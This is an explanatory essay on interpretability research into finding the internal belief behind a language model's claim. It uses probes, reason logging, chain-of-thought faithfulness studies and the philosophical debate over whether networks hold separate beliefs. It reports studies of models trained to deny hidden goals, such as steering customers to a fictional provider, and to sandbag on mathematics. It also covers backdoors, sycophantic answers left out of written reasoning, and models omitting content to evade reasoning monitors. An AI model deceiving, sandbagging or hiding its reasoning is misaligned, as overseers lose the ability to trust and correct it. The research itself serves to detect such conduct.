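# Finding the Internal Belief Behind a Language Model's Claim

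## The question and the background it needs

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Much of that text makes statements about the world, and people act on them. A reader can check a statement against the facts, but the statement alone does not show whether some state inside the network represents the world as the statement describes it, or whether that state helped produce the words. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what AI systems do in terms people can understand, have built several kinds of tools for studying these questions, but none can yet reliably identify the internal state behind an arbitrary statement in open-ended text.

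### The museum example

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant about a museum, and the model answers, "The museum is closed today." The model could have arrived at this answer in quite different ways. It may have learned in training that the museum closes on Mondays, and found today's date, a Monday, in its instructions. It may have just read a notice on a web page that a burst pipe had closed the museum. Or the user may have asked, "The museum's closed today, isn't it?" and the model simply agreed.

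A *claim* is a statement in the model's output that can be true or false. The *asserted proposition* is the content of the claim, here that the museum is closed today. An *internal proposition* is a state inside the model that represents something as being the case, which requires more than having the topic of museums active. An internal proposition is a *belief* if the model treats it as true in its processing. This is a functional definition that assumes nothing about consciousness. The *basis* of a claim is the internal proposition or propositions that caused the model to make it.

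The basis can differ from the asserted proposition. In the Monday case, the model asserts that the museum is closed today, but the basis is two other propositions, that the museum shuts on Mondays and that today is Monday. Nobody can tell from the outside whether the model combines these into the conclusion before it writes anything, or whether they make the word "closed" more likely without any internal state representing the conclusion.

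So we can ask two questions about the sentence. Does the model represent the claim as true? And what was the claim based on?

Either question can be answered while the other stays open. Suppose a perfectly reliable instrument shows that the model represents the museum as closed today. The reading would be the same whether the model relied on its memory or on the web page. If the museum turns out to be open, the reading therefore won't help anyone find out whether the opening hours from training or the web page was out of date, and the remedies differ. In the leading-question case, suppose an experimenter reruns the conversation with a neutral question and the model answers that the museum is open. The user's suggestion evidently made the difference, so the basis was probably something like the proposition that the user thinks the museum is closed. But the experimenter still does not know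 whether the suggestion changed what the model represents about the museum, which would be gullibility, or whether the model still represented it as open and wrote the opposite, which would be closer to flattery.

In a mixed case, the model learned in training that the museum closes on Mondays and represents it as closed, but it would have agreed with this user anyway. Its belief matches the claim but did not produce it. Anyone who checks only for the belief will mistake this case for one where the belief produced the claim.

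### Several claims in one sentence

Each claim needs a basis, and a sentence can contain several claims or none. *D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting false or unsupported text from a model's internal states, defines a claim as a checkable assertion expressed by a whole sentence or part of one. In its example, a sentence that dates both the introduction of the transformer architecture and the release of ChatGPT contains two claims, either of which could be wrong alone. A sentence that calls one architecture more elegant than another contains none, because it expresses a preference. If the assistant had written "The museum is closed today because of a burst pipe, but it opens at ten tomorrow", the closure and its cause might come from the web page and the opening time from training. That sentence would then need at least two separate matches.

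The same paper helps with the first of the two questions by separating whether the available evidence supports a claim from what the model's internal states indicate about it. For the latter, Raimondi and colleagues define the model-internal truth belief, which is the probability that the claim is supported, as judged by an ideal, perfectly calibrated probe with access to everything the model computes. They grant that nobody can build this probe. Even the ideal probe's judgment would not quite be the model's belief in the functional sense, because the probe might infer that a claim is doubtful from signs of general confusion in the network, without the model itself treating the claim as false. Their actual detector is much cruder. It counts how many directions the model's internal states spread across while the model processes a text, and it flags the whole text when the count is high, without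 identifying which claim is at fault.

### What happens inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, or vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention component carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and another component does further computation at each token separately. Both components read from the vectors and add to them without overwriting them. The running vector at each token is the *residual stream*. David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, puts the residual stream of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet at somewhere over 10,000 numbers per token; the exact figure is proprietary. An *activation* is the list of numbers that the model computes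 at one layer and one token while it runs.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into a probability for every token it could write next. It picks one, adds it to the text, and runs again. After writing "The museum is", for example, the model gives some probability to "closed" and some to "open". If it picks "closed", that word is already part of its input by the time it writes "today". This complicates the search for the claim's basis, because activations at the end of the sentence may reflect what the model has just written as much as whatever led it to write that.

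A second distinction is between activations and *weights*. The weights are numbers set in training that stay the same across conversations, while the model computes its activations afresh each time. The Monday rule is in the weights, and the date and the web page come in with the input and exist only in the activations. Chalmers connects this to a distinction in philosophy of mind between dispositional beliefs, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, and occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment. A dispositional belief would correspond to something in the weights, and an occurrent one to something in the activations. Most interpretability tools read activations, so they might miss a rule in the weights that takes the model from "Monday" to "closed" without ever showing up as an activation of its own.

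Three other terms recur in the research. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as truth, from activations. A *feature* is a direction in activation space that often corresponds to a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In an *intervention*, researchers change an activation while the model runs, by removing a component (*ablation*) or adding a direction (*steering*), to see whether the output changes.

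### Thought logging and reason logging

The closest published statement of the goal is Chalmers's argument for *propositional interpretability*, which means explaining AI systems through their attitudes to propositions: what they believe, how probable they consider it, and what they aim at. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because the concepts of killing and of humans are active both in a system that aims to kill humans and in one that aims not to.

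Chalmers sets the concrete challenge of *thought logging*. A thought logger would take the computational facts about an AI system as input, perhaps with some facts about its environment, and produce a running list of the system's attitudes. The paper's sample log, about chess, records in order the goal of winning the game, a judgment with a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log isn't feasible, because a system that believes the museum is closed arguably also believes, dispositionally, endless trivial consequences, such as that the museum is closed or the moon is cheese. Chalmers suggests restricting the log to active attitudes, ranking attitudes by significance, or letting a user search for attitudes that meet some criterion.

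*Reason logging* also records the system's reasons for its attitudes. Chalmers proposes support links, which run from an earlier attitude to a later one if the first played a substantial role in forming the second. A further extension, mechanism logging, would record which internal mechanisms were responsible.

In the museum example, a reason log for the first history would contain the judgments that the museum shuts on Mondays and that today is Monday, both linked to the judgment that it is closed today, which would in turn be linked to the assertion. In the leading-question case, the link to the assertion would start from a judgment about what the user thinks or from a goal of agreeing. That log might lack the judgment that the museum is closed, or contain it with no link to the assertion, which is the mixed case described earlier. A plain thought log would therefore be enough to tell whether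 the model represents the asserted proposition as true, but identifying the basis for the assertion requires the links.

Matching a claim to its basis requires less than Chalmers's proposal in one respect, because it needs only the entries that lead to a particular assertion and can ignore the system's other entries. But it depends entirely on the links, which are the least developed part of the proposal. Chalmers does not define a "substantial role", and testing for one is a separate problem. In 2025, Chalmers found no existing method that was both broad and reliable. The reason for optimism is that researchers with access to a model can record every number it computes and rerun it under altered conditions, whereas no one has a full record of what a human brain is doing.

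Some philosophers would object to this vocabulary. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls it highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs, or can make assertions at all, in the full sense. Chalmers avoids this problem by speaking of generalized attitudes that require no mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents the current temperature and aims at a target temperature. The functional sense of "belief" likewise makes no claim about what models are like as minds, and it is enough for the museum example.

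### Why the model's written reasoning does not settle the matter

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* is already in sentences and often includes goals and degrees of confidence, so it looks much like a ready-made thought log. If the reasoning reads "the website has a closure notice, so the museum must be closed", a reader may ask why we need to look any further for the model's belief.

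*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the written reasoning, and unfaithful when the prompt influences the answer directly, bypassing what is written. Unfaithful reasoning may be plausible, and may even correlate with the answer, without representing the computation that produced it.

A model's written reasoning often omits the influence of a leading question. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints toward particular answers. Young then checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in the 10,276 cases where it had changed the answer. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. For sycophancy hints, which play on a model's tendency to go along with someone's opinion, the average was 53.9%, so a reader of the reasoning would have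 missed what changed the answer in nearly half of those cases. The exact figure is uncertain because it is hard to decide what counts as an acknowledgment. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and on sycophancy hints some of them agreed barely more often than chance. Still, the true rate would have to be much higher than 53.9% before anyone could rely on the written reasoning for a single claim.

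Reasoning that mentions the right things can still mislead about which of them mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step in a model's reasoning by resampling. Let V(s) be the probability that the model reaches its original final answer if it continues from the text s, and Q(s, a) the same probability once step a has been added. The importance of the step is the difference,

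A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

which they estimated by letting the model continue 50 times from each point. In one geometry problem the model twice remarked that it might have made an error somewhere, in nearly the same words. The first remark changed nothing. The second raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. Other language models, asked to pick out the important steps from the text, did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what the noise in the measurements would allow.

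Du and colleagues also found that a model's answer may be largely settled before it starts reasoning. When a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, reasoned at length, 61% of its responses were more likely than not to end in the correct answer from the first step onward. When an answer is settled that early, the text that follows can hardly be its basis. However, Du and colleagues tested small models on mathematics, and larger ones may behave differently.

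Newer models need the written steps even less. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, reported on its pre-release tests of frontier models. Several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated". According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps, while the limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Working out that a museum is closed from its opening hours and the date takes a person a few seconds,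 so a model does not need to write any of it down.

AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The report doesn't measure how often models do this in ordinary use, without such instructions. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could also reason better without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase a model's control over what it writes. They call their measures of both abilities imperfect proxies, but expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve.

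AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehavior is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. A short factual claim is nearly the opposite, since it takes little reasoning and its basis is easy to hide. Monitoring is also an easier task because it requires only detecting that something is wrong, whereas finding the basis of a claim requires identifying its particular cause, even when nothing is wrong.

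Written reasoning is still a useful source of hypotheses. If it mentions the closure notice, a researcher can delete the notice and see whether the answer changes. The reasoning can also affect the answer, since the model reads its own earlier text when it writes the answer. But even when a written step did produce the claim, that step is itself a claim, and the researcher still has to find out what it is based on.

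### Four ways of looking inside

The alternative is to work from the activations. One approach trains probes on *contrast pairs*, inputs that differ only in the property of interest, such as a statement and its negation, and uses them to test whether the model represents the asserted proposition as true. Another first trains a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary of features, then looks up which entries were active when the model made the claim. Attribution methods start from a single output and draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output. An *activation verbalizer* is a second language model trained to describe the first one's activations in ordinary sentences, which might express a proposition that no one had thought to look for. Of these methods, only attribution is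 designed to identify causes. Researchers need to confirm a reading from a probe, dictionary or verbalizer with an intervention before they can use it to explain why the model called the museum closed.

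## What would count as an internal proposition

### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

A *proposition* is true or false, unlike a *concept* such as cat, election or Golden Gate Bridge. On one standard view, which Chalmers uses, a proposition is a structure of concepts. For example, the proposition that the Golden Gate Bridge is large combines the concepts Golden Gate Bridge and large. An *attitude* is a system's stance toward a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, giving it a probability of 0.25, or supposing it to see what would follow.

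A list of active concepts can't distinguish "Kill humans" from "Don't kill humans" because it leaves out how the concepts are combined. Adding *not* to the list wouldn't help much, because "Kill mice, not humans" and "Kill humans, not mice" contain the same concepts. Even a correctly structured proposition doesn't specify the system's attitude toward it. An AI system may believe that lenders often refuse loans to members of some group, or it may have that outcome as its goal, and the proposition is the same in both cases.

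The missing structure affects at least one proposed tool for monitoring models, which reads the *verbalizable workspace*, a small part of the residual stream whose directions correspond to words the model is inclined to output. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, point out that "the model plans to deceive the user" contains the same concepts as "the user plans to deceive the model." To test whether the workspace distinguishes such pairs, they gave three open models sentences in which, for example, a doctor treats a nurse or a nurse treats a doctor, and varied the word order and grammar so that position didn't reveal who treated whom. They trained probes on the activations to identify whether a given person performed or received the action. At the end of the sentence, the probes were right about 98% of the time from the full residual stream but only about 58% of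 the time from the workspace, slightly worse than from a random slice of the same size.

So the networks did contain the information about who did what, mostly outside the part that the monitor reads. That information may not be general. A probe trained on doctors, nurses, teachers and students did worse than chance on drivers and passengers, so the models may have no common code for the person who acts. The workspace also matters for roles in at least one of the three models, where removing its most active directions cut accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74%.

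Reading a proposition from an activation requires an account of why the activation represents that proposition and not another. Chalmers identifies information and use as the two main principles in philosophical theories of mental content. Under the information principle, a state represents what it reliably correlates with, and under the use principle, it represents what the processing and behavior it drives are directed at. A 2023 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues satisfied both. They trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to identify from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the activation for a black piece on square e4 to the one for a white piece, the network made moves that suited the altered board. The correlation alone would have been weak evidence, since a large network's activations carry plenty of information that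 the network may never use.

### Stored beliefs and active ones

A live match uses only the activations from the run in which the model makes its claim. It can detect active propositions directly, but it can detect a belief stored in the weights only if that belief becomes active during the run. To study the stored belief itself, researchers have to question the model in many contexts or change its weights.

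Chalmers describes experiments in which researchers edited a middle layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit affected more than one phrase, since the model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. Yet when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". So the edit did not produce a belief that the model could use whether the prompt began with the tower or with Rome. Some philosophers doubt that networks store separate beliefs at all.

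Some propositions may be neither stored nor active, even though the model could easily work them out. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studies models that read about boxes whose contents change. The text determines what is in every box, but probes on the final token of Llama-3.1-70B did not find this overall state in the residual stream. Perhaps the model works out the contents of a box only when it needs them. So if a live match fails to find a proposition at one token, the model may still have had everything it needed to derive that proposition.

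### Binding names to properties

A network needs some way to keep track of which concepts go together, which researchers call *binding*. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) uses binding to read whole propositions from activations. In its opening example, the aim is to recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist) from the input "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." A method that detected only which concepts were active would find two names and two jobs, but not who has which job.

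Feng and colleagues' *propositional probes* first identify the parts of a proposition. For each of four categories (names, countries, foods and occupations), they trained a probe with one direction in activation space for each item on a fixed list. At every token, the probe compares the activation with each of these directions and returns the best match, or nothing if no match is strong enough. In the example, the name probe should respond at "Greg" and the occupation probe at "nurse".

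The probes must then pair the pieces. Earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt had found that the activation at a name or property is roughly the sum of two vectors:

Z(Greg) = f(Greg) + b(1), Z(nurse) = f′(nurse) + b′(1).

The f vectors encode the words, and the b vectors work like matching tags. "Laura" and "physicist" have the matching tags b(2) and b′(2). If a researcher swaps the tags of Greg and Laura, the model answers as if Greg were the physicist.

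Feng and colleagues looked for the directions in which the tags lie. They took sentences about where two people live and erased the tags by moving them to their midpoint. The model could then only guess who lived where, so its average probability of a correct answer was 0.5. They wrote F(x, y) for the probability of a correct answer after a small change x to the activation at a name and a small change y to the activation at a country. F rises above 0.5 if x and y fit together as tags. The matrix of second derivatives of F, taken once with respect to x and once with respect to y, shows which changes fit together. Its 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120, form the *binding subspace*. When the researchers swapped two people's activations only within this subspace, the model swapped their countries. This worked even in passages about three people, although the matrix came from passages about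 two.

The strength of the binding between tokens s and t is then

d(s, t) = Zₛᵀ U S² Uᵀ Zₜ,

where U contains the directions of the binding subspace and S their strengths. For each property in the passage, the algorithm picks the name with the highest score. If "nurse" scores higher with "Greg" than with "Laura", the output is WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, using a 13-billion-parameter model called Tulu 2. They tested them on short stories built around six facts each, and on Spanish translations of those stories. They also made the model answer wrongly, either by putting the instruction "Always answer the opposite." before the passage or by training in a backdoor, a hidden flaw that made it give wrong answers about Spanish passages. The table gives the average overlap between the recovered propositions and the true ones. Overlap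 is the number of propositions in both lists divided by the number in either.

| Input | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Stories with the "opposite" instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations with the backdoor | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The instruction made the model's answers much less accurate but left the decoded propositions as accurate as before. This is good evidence that the model still represented the passage correctly even when it answered wrongly. But the probes recovered all six facts for only 55% of the ordinary stories and 26% of the Spanish ones, and the backdoor lowered the Spanish figure to 9%.

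The paper presents gender bias as a third setting in which the decoded propositions stay faithful, but the result is weaker there. Feng and colleagues wrote passages that state the gender of people in stereotypically male or female jobs. The model's answers leaned toward the stereotype, and the binding scores did too, but significantly less. They conclude that the bias affects both how the model binds the facts and how it answers questions about them.

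The largest limitation is that the probes cover only 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations. Neither "nurse" nor "physicist" is on the list of occupations, so the probes as trained could not decode the paper's own opening example. They also don't read the relation from the activations, but infer WorksAs from the fact that the property is an occupation. If they picked up "Greg" and "lawyer" in "Greg is not a lawyer" or "Greg fired his lawyer", they would return WorksAs(Greg, lawyer), the same problem as with "Don't kill humans". Binding was also harder to read with more than two people. In a passage about three, the score did not clearly separate the second from the third. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) makes some progress on relations. It reports a low-dimensional subspace that encodes one index for the entity and another for the type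 of relation, each numbered in order of appearance.

### Tests for belief

Propositional probes don't distinguish a proposition that the model treats as true from one that it represents only because the passage mentions it, so decoding a proposition doesn't show that the model believes it. Researchers who build lie detectors have to make this distinction, because they need examples in which a model says one thing and believes another.

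Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, divide the evidence for a belief into behavioral evidence, from what the model writes and does; internal evidence, from its activations; and instillation evidence, from how someone put the belief there. They don't consider any of these sufficient alone. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, needed a rule for labeling data. They count a model as believing a statement in a given context if at least one of these conditions holds:

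- The context contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the result of a tool the model used.
- Some pressure makes the model deny the statement, but it affirms the statement when researchers remove the pressure and change nothing else.
- The model performed well in training on data where success required internalizing the statement.

Evidence in the context is convenient because anyone can label the example without studying the model. But it shows what a competent reader would conclude, and the model may not have drawn that conclusion. In the box experiments, the text determined the contents of every box, but the final activation did not contain that information. Cooney and colleagues add that a model may not adopt facts from its context if it finds them implausible.

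Removing the pressure works well if the pressure affects only what the model says, not what it believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues selected multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, added a hint from an answer key, and counted a changed answer as deceptive. But an answer key is evidence about the right answer, so the model may have changed its mind. As with the leading question about the museum, the neutral question shows what the model believed without the hint, but not what it believed after seeing it.

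Behavior can also be a reflex. Researchers have trained password-locked models to do badly at some task unless the prompt contains a password. Such a model has an ability that it doesn't always show, but it may have no representation of holding anything back. Cooney and colleagues quote the developers of one set of these models, who say the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", meaning deliberately underperforming.

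A better behavioral test is whether the supposed belief affects tasks where it matters only indirectly. Cooney and colleagues trained some models to assume that the user was female and others to assume that the user was male, and trained all of them to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, one of the models trained to assume a female user chose the feminine *contente*. Across new tasks like this, their better pair of models followed the trained assumption 78% of the time. An earlier model from other researchers, also trained to assume a female user, assumed a male one in 23% of cases. It would be hard to explain the 78% as a response learned only for the training questions.

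Training can instill a belief that is active only in some contexts. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers toward a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny having this goal, but to behave as before with free-tier customers. Their probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers as false, but only 2% of the same denials to free-tier customers, which is no more than its false-alarm rate. The weights were the same in both cases, so a researcher who attributes a belief to a model because of its training also has to specify the contexts in which the model holds it.

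Internal evidence can also be hard to interpret. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to underperform on mathematics questions in English and to deny doing so. On new mathematics problems, it reasoned about underperforming 94% of the time, which is strong behavioral evidence that it knew it was doing so. Yet when Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a probe for this model, of the same type as the one that did so well on Bird Labs, the probe could barely tell the model's false denials from its honest ones. Its AUROC was 0.63, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The score rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the hidden behavior.

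Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was working correctly and that the model may not have believed it had the goal when asked. Both findings make sense if the belief is active when the model does mathematics but not when it discusses its goals. But the example in the context was also evidence about the model's behavior, so the higher score might mean only that the model had read it. The reasoning is also circular, because researchers need reliable labels to test a probe and are now using the probe to question a label. Cooney and colleagues describe a similar circularity in building the tests. To show that a model believes something other than what it says, researchers must already be able to detect the belief in at least one setting, so the tests leave out the beliefs that are hardest to detect.

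A reasonable working standard for matching claims to beliefs is to attribute a belief to the model only in the context where it makes the claim, and only when at least two kinds of evidence agree. The French translations and the Bird Labs denials come close to meeting that standard. For the mathematics model, the evidence from new problems still conflicts with the evidence from direct questions.

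### The objection that behavior comes first

Friedman and Duede argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026) that this research starts in the wrong place. The usual method is to list what a belief does, find an internal state that does those things, and call it a belief. They take the list from Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, who count an internal representation as a belief if it is generally accurate, coheres with the system's other representations, works the same way across subjects, and guides the output.

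Friedman and Duede object that states other than beliefs can pass this test. Their main example is *acceptance*, which means treating a proposition as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it. A defense lawyer may accept a client's innocence throughout a trial, reasoning from it consistently and acting on it, while privately doubting it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly stable across contexts, but acceptance changes with what is at stake. Telling them apart requires varying the evidence and the stakes and observing how the system responds. A probe trained on true and false sentences is too coarse to distinguish the two. It might not even track truth, since "widely believed by experts" would fit most of the same labels.

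Friedman and Duede support the argument with a comparison from neuroscience. Nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather, and feathers make sense only to someone who has already seen birds fly. So they want researchers to begin with how models behave across different prompts, tools and lengths of conversation. In one study they cite, models' stated opinions shifted as the models read and discussed more, and their choices shifted accordingly. The researchers could establish this without looking inside the models or deciding whether they have beliefs. Friedman and Duede say that internal methods are worth pursuing, but deny that they provide the largest part of the explanation.

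The best reply is that behavior is necessary but not enough. By the use test, a state's content depends partly on what it leads the system to do, so researchers cannot interpret a state without observing its effects. But they can use internal evidence as well. Chalmers recalls an older dispute about how to work out what a person believes, in which Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter only behavioral facts and David Lewis allowed all the physical facts. The physical facts include the behavioral ones, so Lewis's interpreter has all the evidence that Davidson's has.

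For a single claim, the additional facts can matter a great deal. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. With the written reasoning removed, the conversations had the same structure, yet a probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Friedman and Duede could fairly answer that the models behave differently in other conversations, and that the researchers used such differences to label the denials. That is a good reason to calibrate probes against behavior. But behavior in other conversations shows what a model tends to believe, which a line in the system prompt can change, as it did for the Bird Labs model. To find out what lay behind a particular claim, researchers also need evidence from the run that produced it.

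None of these experiments varied the stakes in the way needed to separate acceptance from belief. Defining belief functionally, as whatever the model treats as true in its processing, may not separate them either. The distinction matters more for whether the model believes its claim than for what the claim is based on. If an accepted proposition caused the model to make the claim, it is the basis even if the model does not believe it.

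## Whether a network's beliefs are separate enough to be causes

If one proposition is the basis of a claim, it must have helped to produce the claim while other propositions the model believes did not. That is possible only if the model's beliefs are separate enough to have effects independently. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that the beliefs in some neural networks are not this separate. They were writing about human belief and connectionism, a research program that models the mind with networks of simple units. The argument applies more directly to language models because they are neural networks, so nobody has to show that a neural network is a good model of them.

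### Inspector Clouseau and Alice

Ramsey and colleagues think ordinary psychology makes three assumptions about beliefs and desires, which they together call *propositional modularity*. First, beliefs are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one at a time. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Second, beliefs have meanings, which people use to explain each other. Someone who thinks snow will delay the train, and then learns that it is snowing, will usually conclude that the train will be late. Third, beliefs are causes, and one belief can produce an effect while another plays no part in it.

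Their main example of an idle belief involves Inspector Clouseau. A butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. Either belief is enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying. Ordinary psychology assumes there is a fact about whether he relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. He may have known for months that the hotel was closed without using that knowledge on this occasion.

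The same holds for desires. Alice wants to send some e-mail and talk to her research assistant, and she can do both at her office. She may have gone only to talk to the assistant, even though the e-mail would have been reason enough on its own. This is like the model that believes the museum is closed but says so only to agree with the user.

Most earlier models of human memory fit this picture. In a semantic network, for example, each proposition has its own node, linked to the concepts it involves. Deleting the node removes that proposition and leaves the others intact, and a researcher can list the nodes that became active during any memory search.

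### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues then built a network that does not fit this description. Network A judged 16 propositions about dogs, cats and fish, ten of them true and six false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each proposition was encoded as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. Each hidden unit added up the inputs, weighted by the strength of its connections, plus a number of its own called a bias. The output unit did the same with the hidden units' outputs. Training adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

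The trained network also gave correct answers about propositions it had never seen, accepting that cats have legs and rejecting that cats have scales. According to Ramsey and colleagues, it makes no sense to ask, for example, whether Network A worked out that cats have legs from the fact that cats have paws or from the fact that dogs have legs. Every answer depends on many weights, biases and hidden units, each of which helps to store many propositions. No part of the network stands for "Dogs have legs", so no such part could have been active or idle when the network produced its answer.

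Network B learned the same 16 propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". The addition would be easy to find in a semantic network, but the weights and biases of the two trained networks differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the extra proposition. Ramsey and colleagues thought the comparison also suggested that networks which store the information that dogs have fur may have nothing else in common that can be described in terms of units and weights. If so, a method that finds a belief in one model may not work on another.

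Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, reduces the argument to four steps:

1. The network has no separate, identifiable part that represents an individual proposition.
2. Therefore the representation of a particular proposition cannot plausibly play a causal role in what the network computes.
3. Ordinary psychology holds that particular beliefs do play causal roles on particular occasions.
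4. Therefore, if networks of this kind are the best models of human thought, ordinary psychology is false.

Ramsey and colleagues argue that if such networks are the best models, then beliefs don't exist, just as caloric, the fluid that scientists once identified with heat, doesn't exist. They don't claim that the networks are the best models, and they admit that it is a judgment call whether to conclude that beliefs don't exist or only that we were wrong about them. When Copernicus's astronomy replaced Ptolemy's, people concluded that Ptolemy had been wrong about the planets, not that the planets didn't exist.

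### Where the beliefs might be hiding

Some critics objected that Network A is only a toy model. Ramsey and colleagues could agree without giving up their claim, because it is a conditional, which can be true even if its first half is false. The more interesting objections come from attempts to find separate beliefs in the network.

The network may have a discrete code that is hard to see. A word processor, for example, may scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory, so that nobody looking at the memory could find the sentence. Someone who understood the system could still erase that sentence and leave the rest of the document intact. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out a hidden code of this sort in their networks, and that its discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but they insisted that critics give some reason to expect one. That was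 a fair demand in 1990, and much of today's interpretability research is, in effect, a search for such a code.

Another proposal identifies beliefs with activation patterns. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values (21, 75, 73, 12), and this pattern could be the belief. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last, whereas an activation pattern disappears as soon as the network moves on to another input. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they probably weren't thinking about it until now. A network also has only one activation pattern at a time, while people hold many beliefs at once.

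That is a good reply about stored beliefs, but it matters less for finding the basis of a claim, where the aim is to find what was active when the model made it. A transformer also has a separate activation for each token and layer, so it isn't limited to one pattern.

The last proposal is that a belief is a lasting disposition to produce an activation pattern, much as a sugar cube is disposed to dissolve even while it is dry. Ramsey and colleagues object that these dispositions can't act one at a time. If Clouseau's brain were a larger version of Network A, it would have one disposition to respond to questions about the hotel and another to respond to questions about the train. But the same weights underlie both, so when Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying, it is unclear what it would mean for one disposition to have contributed and the other not. This is their strongest reply, and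 it could apply to the museum example, since the rule about Mondays is in the model's weights together with everything else it learned.

### Causes without separate parts

Egan accepts that many networks have no separate part for each proposition, but argues that a proposition's representation can still be a cause. Something spread across a whole network can have effects, and Ramsey and colleagues never argue otherwise. Egan compares this to the gene for sickle-cell anemia, whose molecules may not form a significant unit in biochemistry, even though geneticists can say that the gene causes the disease. The example is a little unfortunate, since biochemists have traced the disease to a change in a single letter of DNA. But Egan is right that a cause at one level of description need not be a neat unit at the level below.

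Two beliefs can share all their units and still act separately. In a layer with only two units, for example, the belief about the hotel might add (1, 1) to the activation and the belief about the train might add (1, −1). With both beliefs active, the activation is (2, 0). Both beliefs use both units, so neither has a location of its own, but subtracting (1, 1) removes the hotel belief and leaves the train belief's (1, −1) unchanged.

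This way of keeping beliefs separate fails if the layer has to hold too many of them. Suppose a third belief adds (2, 0). An activation of (2, 0) could then come from the third belief alone or from the other two together, and later layers would receive the same input either way. Network A had only four hidden units, which left little room for separate directions. A large language model has far more room, and it seems to use only a small fraction of its features at once. Chalmers cites a sparse autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million dictionary entries, of which only about 100 were active at a time.

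Forster and Saidel, in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994), offered an actual network as a counterexample to the original argument. Egan describes it as a very simple network in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is distributed. A defender of the original argument might answer that whatever can act separately is not truly distributed. This dispute over the word "distributed" hardly matters for matching claims to beliefs, because if researchers can switch off one belief and leave the other active, they can find out which one caused the claim.

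But Egan's criticism shows only that the beliefs in a network could act separately, not that they do in any given network. We can say that Clouseau relied on his belief about the train and not his belief about the hotel only if some possible change to the system would affect one belief without affecting the other.

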